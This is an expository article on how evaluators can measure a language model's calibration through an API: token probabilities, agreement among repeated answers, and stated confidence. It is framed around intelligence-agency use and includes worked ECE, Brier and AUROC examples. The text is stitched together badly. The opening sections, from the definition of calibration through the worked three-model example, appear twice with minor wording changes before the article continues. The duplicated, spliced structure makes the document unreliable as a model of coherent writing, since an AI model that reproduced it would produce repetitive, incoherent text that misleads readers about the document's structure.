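# Measuring a language model's confidence through an API: token probabilities, repeated answers and stated confidence in government evaluation

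## Calibration and the three ways to read a model's confidence

Calibration is how closely a source's confidence in its answers matches how often those answers are right. Statisticians use it to judge anyone or anything that issues probabilities, such as a weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain. It also applies to a large language model once someone assigns probabilities to the model's answers. The model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are correct, about 60% of those given 60%, and so on.

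Suppose an intelligence analyst asks a tool built on such a model whether a neighbouring state will call up its reservists before the end of the month, and the tool replies "90% likely". An evaluator advising the agency on whether to rely on the tool has to find out whether replies like that one are right nine times in ten. A single reply cannot settle this, since an event with a 90% chance still fails to happen one time in ten. The evaluator needs many replies with the same figure and a record of what turned out to be true. Even then, the number of correct replies will vary by chance. A perfectly calibrated tool that gives 90% a hundred times will usually be right between 84 and 96 times.

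Agencies already face this problem. According to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects "AI co-workers" in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* lists what level of confidence should accompany machine-generated insights as one of the practical questions. Developers' documents offer little help. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public technical reports of nine model families, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures. They offer this as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

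### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model reads and writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs it picks one, adds it to the text, and the model computes a fresh set of probabilities for the next place. Every token in the finished answer therefore has a probability that the model gave it at the moment of writing. This is its token probability, or logprob, because software usually reports the logarithm. Multiplying the token probabilities together gives the probability of the whole answer, word for word:

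$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token in place $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything the model has written before it.

The software picks each token partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. In effect, the software raises each token's probability to the power of one over the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 0.67 and 0.33. At temperatures close to zero, the software picks the most likely token almost every time, so repeated runs of the same question give nearly identical answers.

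Developers first train a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant, for instance by rewarding the replies that human raters prefer, and changes its token probabilities. Researchers disagree about how this affects calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, citing OpenAI's report on GPT-4, say that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training and worse afterwards, even where accuracy rises. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, compared versions of the open Qwen3 models with and without post-training and found the post-trained ones better calibrated at every size. The developers, methods and questions all differed, so an evaluator cannot assume that post-training has improved or worsened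 a new model's calibration. Some post-training also produces a reasoning model, which writes out long reasoning before its answer, and vendors often hide that text from the user.

How much of this an evaluator can inspect depends on where the model runs. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and see every probability. With API-only access, the evaluator sends prompts to a model on the vendor's machines and receives only what the vendor chooses to return. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside access into levels. Black-box access means sending prompts and receiving outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, and the paper places token probabilities and control over sampling at this level. White-box access opens up the whole system. *Frontier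 AI Auditing* (2026) describes third-party access as often limited to a black-box API and dependent on the developer's discretion. It recommends that minimum access preferably include control over settings such as temperature and reasoning effort.

The labels are used loosely, though. Tao and colleagues count token probabilities among their black-box methods in the text, but their table of methods marks them as not black-box. An evaluator will learn more by asking a vendor which fields and settings its interface offers. Several leading vendors now offer no token probabilities.

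### The three signals

The token score is calculated from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, often as their geometric mean, which keeps a long answer from scoring low merely because it has more tokens. For example, a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 has a geometric mean of 0.6. The evaluator needs the token probabilities, either from the vendor or from running a model whose weights are available.

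To measure answer agreement, the evaluator asks the model the same question several times and counts how many answers have the same meaning. If eight of ten answers name the same port, the agreement is 0.8. Papers also call this sampling consistency or self-consistency. It works through any interface that returns text, but it requires many calls and some randomness in the sampling, because at a temperature of zero the answers would agree on any question. Tao and colleagues left it out of their tests partly because of its cost and partly because it reflects uncertainty about the question as a whole rather than about a particular answer.

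Stated confidence, which papers call verbalized confidence, is the number or words a model gives when a prompt asks how sure it is. Measuring it takes one API call, and the API only has to return text. Tao and colleagues also scored hedges in ordinary replies, such as "probably" and "might", by having a second model rate how much doubt they convey.

Papers sometimes use the same names for different calculations. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares all three signals on reasoning models, but it computes its token-probability signal from the stated confidence rather than from the answer's tokens. The signal is the average of the ten digits that could begin the stated confidence, weighted by their probabilities, so if the model splits its probability between 0.6 and 0.9, the result falls between them. The paper's self-consistency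 signal finds the majority answer among repeated runs and averages the confidence stated in those runs. Both signals are refinements of stated confidence, so results for them are weak evidence about the token score or answer agreement as defined above.

Any comparison must also follow what *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) calls an alignment rule, which requires the stated confidence, the token score and the judgment of correctness to refer to the same answer to the same question. An evaluator can easily break this rule by computing the token score of the official answer on file, which does not measure the model's confidence in the answer it wrote.

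### What the measures capture

Scoring takes two things for each question: a confidence $p_i$ between 0 and 1, and a label $y_i$ that is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The most common measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts the $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, usually ten of equal width, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with the larger bins counting for more:

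$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score skips the bins and averages the squared distance between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

For both, lower is better. AUROC looks only at order. It is the chance that a correct answer, drawn at random, received higher confidence than a wrong answer drawn at random, with a tie counting as half:

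$$\text{AUROC} = P(p^{+} > p^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(p^{+} = p^{-})$$

A value of 1 means that every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is guessing.

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 70 right. Model A assigns 90% confidence to every answer. Model B assigns 95% to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 60% to the other 50, of which 25 are right.

Model A has one occupied bin, so its ECE is the difference between 0.90 and 0.70, which is 0.20. Model B has two bins of equal size with gaps of 0.05 and 0.10, so its ECE is 0.075. For the Brier score, Model A's 70 correct answers each contribute 0.1² and its 30 wrong answers each contribute 0.9², which averages to 0.25. Model B's four groups contribute 45 × 0.05², 5 × 0.95², 25 × 0.4² and 25 × 0.6², and dividing the sum by 100 answers gives about 0.176. For AUROC, each model has 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of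 a correct and a wrong answer, and a tie counts as half. All of Model A's pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5. For Model B, the correct answer has the higher confidence in 1,125 pairs, 850 pairs are ties, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 125, so its AUROC is about 0.74.

A third model is worth adding. Model C also gets 70 right, and it attaches 70% to everything.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
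|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence given | 90% on all 100 | 95% on 50, 60% on 50 | 70% on all 100 |
| Correct answers | 70 | 45 and 25 | 70 |
| ECE | 0.20 | 0.075 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.176 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.5 |

All three models have the same accuracy. ECE ranks Model C first, with a perfect score, although its confidence figures don't help an evaluator decide which answers to check. *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) makes the general point that always predicting the overall accuracy gives an ECE of zero but no resolution, meaning no separation between stronger and weaker answers. The Brier score improves with resolution and worsens with miscalibration, so Model B comes first. When all answers in a bin have the same confidence figure, the Brier score is exactly the squared calibration gaps, minus the resolution, plus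 a term that depends only on accuracy (0.21 for all three models). Resolution lowers Model B's score by 0.04, and its calibration gaps raise it by about 0.006. Model A's Brier score of 0.25 is the same as an evaluator would get by assigning 50% to every answer.

An analyst who acts only on answers with at least 90% confidence would act on all of Model A's answers and be wrong 30 times, but would act on 50 of Model B's and be wrong five times.

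Two measures of a real model's confidence can also have similar AUROC but different ECE. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a forecasting model's stated confidence with a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal activations whether the answer will be right. The two had nearly the same AUROC, 0.756 and 0.758. The probe's ECE was 0.044, but the stated confidence was too high. Forecasts stated at 0.93 were correct 70% of the time, and those stated at 0.75 only 44%. An evaluator with enough past results can correct this by replacing each stated figure with the accuracy it has had, at least for questions like the old ones. This would not help Model A, which gives every answer the same confidence and so gives no way to rank them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it ignores whether confidence matches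 accuracy. I think AUROC is more useful for an evaluator who can recalibrate, but there is good reason to report both, as *CALIBER* (2026) does under the names "absolute calibration" and "failure prediction".

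## Calibration and the three ways to read a model's confidence

Calibration is the match between how confident a source of answers is and how often its answers are right. Statisticians use it to judge anyone or anything that gives probabilities, such as a weather forecaster who predicts a 70% chance of rain. It also applies to a large language model, a program that writes text in reply to text, once someone attaches probabilities to the model's answers. The model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are correct, about 60% of those given 60% confidence are correct, and so on.

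Suppose an intelligence analyst asks a tool built on such a model whether a neighbouring state will call up its reservists before the end of the month, and the tool replies "90% likely". An evaluator advising the agency on whether to rely on the tool has to find out whether its 90% replies are right nine times in ten. A single reply cannot show this, since an event with a 90% chance still fails to happen one time in ten. The evaluator needs many replies with the same figure and a record of what turned out to be true. Even a perfectly calibrated tool that gives 90% a hundred times will usually be right between 84 and 96 times, because of chance.

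Agencies already face this problem. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects "AI co-workers" in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* lists, among the practical questions that follow, what level of confidence should accompany machine-generated insights. Developers' own documents offer little help. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) looked through the public technical reports of nine model families, including releases such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures. They offer this as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

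### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model reads and writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs it picks one and adds it to the text, and the model computes a fresh set of probabilities for the next place. Every token in the finished answer therefore has a probability that the model gave it at the moment of writing. This is its token probability, or logprob, because software usually reports the logarithm. Multiplying the token probabilities together gives the probability of the whole answer, word for word:

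$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token in place $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything in the answer before it.

The software picks each token partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. In effect, the software raises each probability to the power of one over the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, 0.5 changes them to about 0.94 and 0.06, and 2 changes them to about 0.67 and 0.33. Close to zero, the software picks the most likely token almost every time, so repeated runs of the same question give nearly identical answers.

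Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, for instance by rewarding replies that human raters prefer, and this changes the probabilities it assigns to tokens. Researchers disagree about how post-training affects calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, relying on OpenAI's report on GPT-4, hold that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training and worse afterwards, even where accuracy rises. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, compared versions of the open Qwen3 models with and without post-training and found the post-trained ones better calibrated across model sizes. These claims are based on different models, so an evaluator cannot assume that either holds for a new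 one. Some post-training also produces a reasoning model, which writes out long reasoning before its answer, and vendors often hide that text from the user.

How much of this an evaluator can inspect depends on where the model runs. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and see every token probability. A model available only through an API runs on the vendor's machines, and the evaluator sends it prompts and receives only what the vendor chooses to return. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside access into levels. Black-box access covers only prompts and outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, and includes both token probabilities and control over sampling. White-box access covers the whole system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes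 third-party access as often limited to a black-box API and dependent on the developer's discretion. It recommends such an API as the minimum, preferably with adjustable settings such as temperature and reasoning effort.

The labels are used loosely, though. Tao and colleagues count token probabilities among their black-box methods in the text but mark them as not black-box in their table. An evaluator learns more by asking a vendor which fields and settings the interface offers than by relying on the labels. Several leading vendors now offer no token probabilities.

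### The three signals

The token score is calculated from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. A common version is their geometric mean, which keeps a long answer from scoring low merely because it has more tokens. For example, an answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.6. The evaluator needs the token probabilities, either from the vendor or from a model whose weights the evaluator has.

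To measure answer agreement, the evaluator asks the model the same question several times and counts how many answers have the same meaning. If eight of ten answers name the same port, the agreement is 0.8. This works through any interface that returns text, but it requires many calls. It also needs some randomness in the sampling, because at a temperature of zero the answers would agree on almost any question. Papers also call this method sampling consistency or self-consistency. Tao and colleagues left it out of their tests, partly because of its cost and partly because it reflects uncertainty about the question as a whole rather than about one particular answer.

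Stated confidence, which papers call verbalized confidence, is the number or wording a model gives when a prompt asks how sure it is. Measuring it takes one API call and requires only the text of the reply. Tao and colleagues also scored hedges in the replies themselves, such as "probably" and "might", by having a second model rate how much doubt they convey.

Papers can use the same name for different calculations. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares all three signals on reasoning models, but it computes its token-probability signal from the model's stated confidence instead of the answer's tokens. It averages the ten digits that could follow "0." in the stated confidence, weighted by their probabilities. Each digit stands for the middle of its range, so an even split between 0.6 and 0.9 gives 0.80. Its self-consistency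 signal finds the majority answer among repeated runs and then averages the confidence stated in those runs. Both signals are refinements of stated confidence, so results for them do not carry over to the probability of the answer's tokens or to agreement between repeated answers.

Any comparison also requires the stated confidence, the token score and the judgment of correctness to refer to the same answer to the same question. Kim and Kang (2026) call this an alignment rule in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. An evaluator can easily break it by computing the token score of the official answer because that is the one on file. That score does not measure the model's confidence in the answer it wrote.

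### The measures and a worked example

Scoring takes two things for each question: a confidence $p_i$ between 0 and 1, and a label $y_i$ that is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The most common measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts the $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, usually ten of equal width, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, with the larger bins counting for more:

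$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

For both, lower is better. AUROC depends only on order. It is the chance that a correct answer, drawn at random, received higher confidence than a wrong answer drawn at random, with a tie counting as half:

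$$\text{AUROC} = P(p^{+} > p^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(p^{+} = p^{-})$$

A value of 1 means that every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is guessing.

Two hypothetical models answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 70 right. Model A assigns 90% confidence to every answer. Model B assigns 95% to 50 answers, 45 of which are right, and 60% to the other 50, 25 of which are right.

Model A has one occupied bin, so its ECE is the gap between 0.90 and 0.70, which is 0.20. Model B has two bins of equal size with gaps of 0.05 and 0.10, so its ECE is 0.075. For the Brier score, Model A's 70 correct answers each add 0.1² and its 30 wrong answers each add 0.9², which averages to 0.25. Model B's four groups add 45 × 0.05², 5 × 0.95², 25 × 0.4² and 25 × 0.6², which averages to about 0.176. For AUROC, each model has 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, and each tie counts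 as half. All of Model A's pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5. For Model B, the correct answer has the higher confidence in 1,125 pairs, the wrong answer has it in 125, and 850 are ties, so its AUROC is about 0.74.

A third model is worth adding. Model C also gets 70 right, and it attaches 70% to everything.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence given | 90% on all 100 | 95% on 50, 60% on 50 | 70% on all 100 |
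| Correct answers | 70 | 45 and 25 | 70 |
| ECE | 0.20 | 0.075 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.176 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.5 |

All three models have the same accuracy. Model C has a perfect ECE, but its confidence figures don't help in deciding which answers to check. *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) makes the general point that always predicting the overall accuracy gives an ECE of zero but no resolution, meaning no separation between stronger and weaker answers. The Brier score reflects both calibration and resolution, and Model B has the best (lowest) score. When all answers in a bin carry the same confidence figure, the Brier score is exactly the squared calibration gaps, minus the resolution, plus a term that depends only on accuracy (0.21 for all three models). Resolution lowers Model B's score by 0.04, and its calibration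 gaps raise it by only 0.006. Model A scores 0.25, the same as giving every answer 50% confidence.

An analyst who acts only on answers with at least 90% confidence would act on all of Model A's answers and be wrong 30 times. With Model B, the analyst would act on 50 answers and be wrong five times.

A real model's confidence can also rank answers well but be poorly calibrated. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a forecasting model's stated confidence with a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal activations whether the answer is right. The two had nearly the same AUROC, 0.756 and 0.758. The probe's ECE was 0.044, but the stated confidence was too high in the upper half of the scale. Forecasts stated at 0.93 were correct 70% of the time, and those stated at 0.75 only 44%. An evaluator with enough past results can correct this by replacing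 each stated figure with the past accuracy of forecasts at that figure, at least for questions like the old ones. This would not help with Model A, because it gives every answer the same figure, which can't be used to rank them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC the less useful measure for deployment because it doesn't measure whether the confidence figures match actual accuracy. For an evaluator who can recalibrate, AUROC is probably the more useful one.

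ECE has no sign, so it does not show whether a model is too confident or not confident enough. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, therefore also report overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy. Their eleven models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The excess was concentrated on hard questions, and there was some underconfidence on easy ones. The gap was far wider in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), for which researchers at Princeton had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. On the 87 problems that survived an audit, its mean stated probability was 0.617, and it resolved about one in ten. The ECE of 0.513 is almost equal to the difference between the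 two averages, so nearly all the calibration error was overconfidence. Choosing problems by their high estimates also favours overestimates, which must account for some of the gap.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel inside a bin. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) describes a bin where half the predictions have a confidence of 0.35 and half 0.65, when all of them should be 0.5. The averages match, so ECE is zero even though every prediction is off by 0.15. Small samples, by contrast, inflate ECE. With 100 questions spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of roughly 0.1 by chance. This matters for test sets that are small because experts had to write them.

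*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested leading models of late 2025 on 300 prediction-market questions and measured ECEs from 0.120 (Claude Opus 4.5) to 0.395 (GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning). Every model except Claude Opus 4.5 had a worse Brier score than uninformed guessing.

### Confidence in an answer and the probability of an event

The tool's "90% likely" can mean two things. If the analyst asks which brigade occupies a garrison, the answer is a name, and 90% is the confidence that the name is correct. If the analyst asks whether the neighbouring state will call up its reservists, the 90% is itself the answer, a forecast. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) defines a forecast as an estimate of the probability that a yes-or-no event happens, given the description of the question. We can observe whether the event occurred but not that probability.

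For yes-or-no events, confidence in the answer and the forecast probability of YES convert into each other. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) uses a prompt that asks for YES or NO plus a confidence from 0 to 1, and computes the Brier score on the probability of YES. A NO with confidence 0.8 is a 0.2 forecast of YES, and the Brier score is the same for both. ECE and AUROC can differ, so a reported figure is hard to interpret without knowing which quantity was used. For example, a model might forecast 50 events at 90%, of which 40 happen, and 50 at 10%, of which none happen. As answers, these are 100 replies at 90% confidence with 90 correct, so the ECE is 0 and the AUROC for telling correct answers from wrong ones is 0.5. As forecasts, both groups are off by ten points, so the ECE is 0.10, and the AUROC for telling events that happen from events that do not is about 0.92.

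With more than two outcomes, the probability that a model's pick is correct can differ even more from its confidence in the forecast as a whole. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) had seven models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup, giving probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win. Each model also gave a separate overall confidence, which the researchers do not treat as the probability that the selected outcome is correct. For two evenly matched teams, a model might give 36%, 30% and 34%. Its pick, the home win, then has a 36% chance of being right, but there may be excellent grounds for thinking that all three probabilities are correct.

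US intelligence agencies distinguish the likelihood of an event from an analyst's confidence in the judgment. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the directive of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that governs analysis across US agencies, ties likelihood terms to percentages. "Very likely" covers 80–95%, which includes the tool's 90%. Confidence depends on the basis for the judgment, such as the quantity and quality of the sources. The directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, but confusion persisted. A National Intelligence University research paper, which draws on information up to April 2019 and which ODNI approved for release in 2024, accepts "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow" with moderate confidence as plausible. It calls an "almost certainly" with low confidence nonsensical, because the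 two scales draw on the same factors. In 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency tried percentages for judgments and letters for sources, but it dropped the pilot.

A token's probability measures how likely the model was to write that token. If the answer is "Yes", this probability might serve as the model's confidence that yes is right. If the answer is "70%", it reflects how likely the model was to write 70 rather than 65 or 80, not how likely the event is. Agreement among repeated answers also depends on the form of the answer. Ten replies of "60%" agree completely on a forecast of 0.6, whereas six replies of "yes" and four of "no" give an agreement of 0.6 on "yes". *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) accordingly treats the probability of a continuation and the number a prompt elicits as separate measurements and does not assume they are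 equal.

Stated confidence can refer to the event, the answer or the evidence behind the answer, depending on the prompt, and "How confident are you?" doesn't specify which. An evaluator who wants more than one of these has to ask for each in a separate field, as Schröder and colleagues did, and score each against the outcome it refers to.

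## Confidence from token probabilities

The easiest answer to score is one token long. Suppose the tool has to name the headquarters of Russia's Pacific Fleet from four options lettered A to D, and reply with a letter. The evaluator needs only the probabilities that the model gives to the four letters as the first token. If these are 0.72, 0.06, 0.01 and 0.01, the remaining 0.20 belongs to tokens such as "The" that would begin some other kind of reply. The evaluator divides by the total for the four letters, 0.80, and gets a token score of 0.90 for A:

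$$c(\text{A}) = \frac{p(\text{A} \mid x)}{p(\text{A} \mid x)+p(\text{B} \mid x)+p(\text{C} \mid x)+p(\text{D} \mid x)}$$

Without the options, the model has to write the name. It might split "Vladivostok" into three tokens, "Vlad", "iv" and "ostok", with probabilities of 0.70, 0.98 and 0.99. Nearly all the doubt is in the first token, where the model could have begun "Petropavlovsk" instead. The probability of the whole word is the product, 0.70 × 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.68. If the API returns logarithms (−0.357, −0.020 and −0.010), the evaluator adds them to get −0.387 and takes the exponential, which also gives about 0.68.

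A correct sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a product of only 0.36. The geometric mean, also called the length-normalised probability, corrects for length:

$$c_{\text{geo}} = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})\right)^{1/T} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})\right)$$

Here $a_1, \dots, a_T$ are the tokens of the answer. The 20-token sentence now scores 0.95, and "Vladivostok" scores exp(−0.387/3), or about 0.88. The plain average of its three token probabilities is 0.89.

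The first figure, 0.68, is the probability that the model writes exactly this word. The second, 0.88, is an average and not the probability of any outcome. It is higher because two nearly automatic tokens raise it, although they have no bearing on where the fleet has its headquarters. Papers differ on which figure they report. *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens, while *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) averages the logarithms of the token probabilities when a label has more than one token.

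### P(True)

A third score comes from a second question. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, let the model answer, then showed it the question together with its answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. The probability of "True" as the next token is P(True). Most later work divides it by the total for the two words:

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p(\text{``True''} \mid x, \hat{a})}{p(\text{``True''} \mid x, \hat{a}) + p(\text{``False''} \mid x, \hat{a})}$$

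Here $\hat{a}$ is the answer the model gave. If "True" has a probability of 0.60 and "False" 0.15, P(True) is 0.80. The score requires a second API call and, because it is computed from token probabilities, is available only where the vendor returns them.

Kadavath and colleagues tested models of up to 52 billion parameters that had not gone through post-training. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than its answers overall. P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50% when the prompt had no examples, but it improved when the prompt included solved examples. Showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them also helped, mainly with short answers.

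Assistants tend to err towards "True". In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open-weight models the same answers both as the model's own reply and as part of the user's message. P(True) was about 16 points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own reply.

### The score belongs to a wording

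Suppose a model is asked which city was the main target of Russia's advance from Belarus in February 2022. It might put 0.55 on "Kyiv", 0.25 on "the Ukrainian capital", 0.12 on the older spelling "Kiev", and 0.08 on wrong answers. The first three replies mean the same thing, so the model's probability of answering correctly is 0.92, but an evaluator who scores only the one it wrote will get 0.55, 0.25 or 0.12. A low product of token probabilities can therefore mean that the model is unsure of the fact, or only that the answer can be worded in several ways. Dividing by length doesn't distinguish the two cases.

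Kadavath and colleagues describe the same ambiguity between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". They gave the model lettered options, so every answer was a single token and could not be paraphrased. P(True) also avoids the problem, because the model judges an answer whose wording is already fixed. The probability of a meaning can be well calibrated even when the probability of a wording is not. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues report that models without post-training are well calibrated on open-ended questions when confidence comes from the meanings of sampled answers. This method requires repeated answers, so it is a form of answer agreement.

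### The score depends on the text before the answer

Every token probability depends on the text before it, so changing only the prompt format can change the score. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell, and even their largest model chose that option too rarely. Assistants also often open with "Certainly" or "Sure", and the first token is then unrelated to the answer.

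With a reasoning model, the most important part of the preceding text is the model's own working-out. The model's overall probability of an answer $a$ is a sum over every working-out $r$ it might have written:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid x)\; p(a \mid x, r)$$

Suppose the question is which of two brigades occupies a garrison, and the model has only three possible workings-out.

| Working-out | Chance that the model writes it | Probability of "4th Brigade" after it | Probability of "9th Brigade" after it |
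|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Third | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The overall probability of "4th Brigade" is 0.50 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.01, or about 0.69, and the probability of "9th Brigade" is about 0.31. But the evaluator sees only one run. If the model writes the third working-out in that run, it answers "9th Brigade" with a token score of 0.99, although it would give that answer in fewer than a third of runs.

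The score is so high because a finished working-out usually contains the conclusion, and the answer repeats it. So the score mostly measures the probability that the model will copy its conclusion correctly. The uncertainty about the garrison is in $p(r \mid x)$, the distribution over possible workings-out, and a single run shows only one of them.

In practice no one can compute the full sum, because there are astronomically many possible workings-out. One of 1,000 tokens with an average (geometric mean) probability of 0.9 per token has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) approximates the sum by keeping at most ten important tokens of the working-out and changing them one at a time, only to alternatives with a probability above 0.01. Calling the model repeatedly estimates the sum more directly. *PiCSAR* (2025), a method for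 choosing between several runs on one question, computes the logarithms of $p(r \mid x)$ and $p(a \mid x, r)$ separately. Added together, they give the logarithm of a single term of the sum, which favours short workings-out and is far too small to read as a confidence.

Experiments support this. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tracked the probability of the final answer as Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text, worked through maths problems. The probability rose at nearly the same rate whether the answer turned out right or wrong. Merdjanovska and colleagues measured token scores for Qwen3-32B on four classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. The AUROC was 0.623 when the model answered directly and 0.529, little better than guessing, when it reasoned first. In Wang and colleagues' tests on MedXpertQA, a hard set of medical questions, Qwen3-4B got 17.6%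 right after writing out its reasoning. The ECE of its token score was 0.808, which implies an average score near 0.98, and the AUROC was 0.505.

### Post-training and the crowding near 1

Very high scores can also have causes other than reasoning. In *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), the research group Kensho had GPT-4o complete a sentence with the colour of a marble drawn blindly from a bag of 99 red and 98 blue ones. GPT-4o gave red a probability of 99.7%, but the correct figure is just over 50%.

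In 2020, *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* found that the probabilities models such as T5 gave to candidate answers poorly matched how often those answers were correct. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on lettered multiple-choice questions, and it improved with model size and with examples in the prompt. A version of their model trained on human preferences looked badly miscalibrated. This did not surprise them, because such training pushes a model's predictions towards whatever earns the most reward. Changing the temperature to 2.5 largely repaired the calibration on three tests.

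OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exam questions as 73.7% before post-training and 74.0% after, so the loss of calibration that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe did not come from more wrong answers. The two researchers also point to incentives, since most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which rewards confident guessing.

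Later studies of open-weight models mostly agree. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that calibration was significantly worse after instruction tuning, a common form of post-training, in every model they examined. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six models before and after post-training on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They read the probabilities of the option letters directly, without having the models reason first, and scored all four options for each question.

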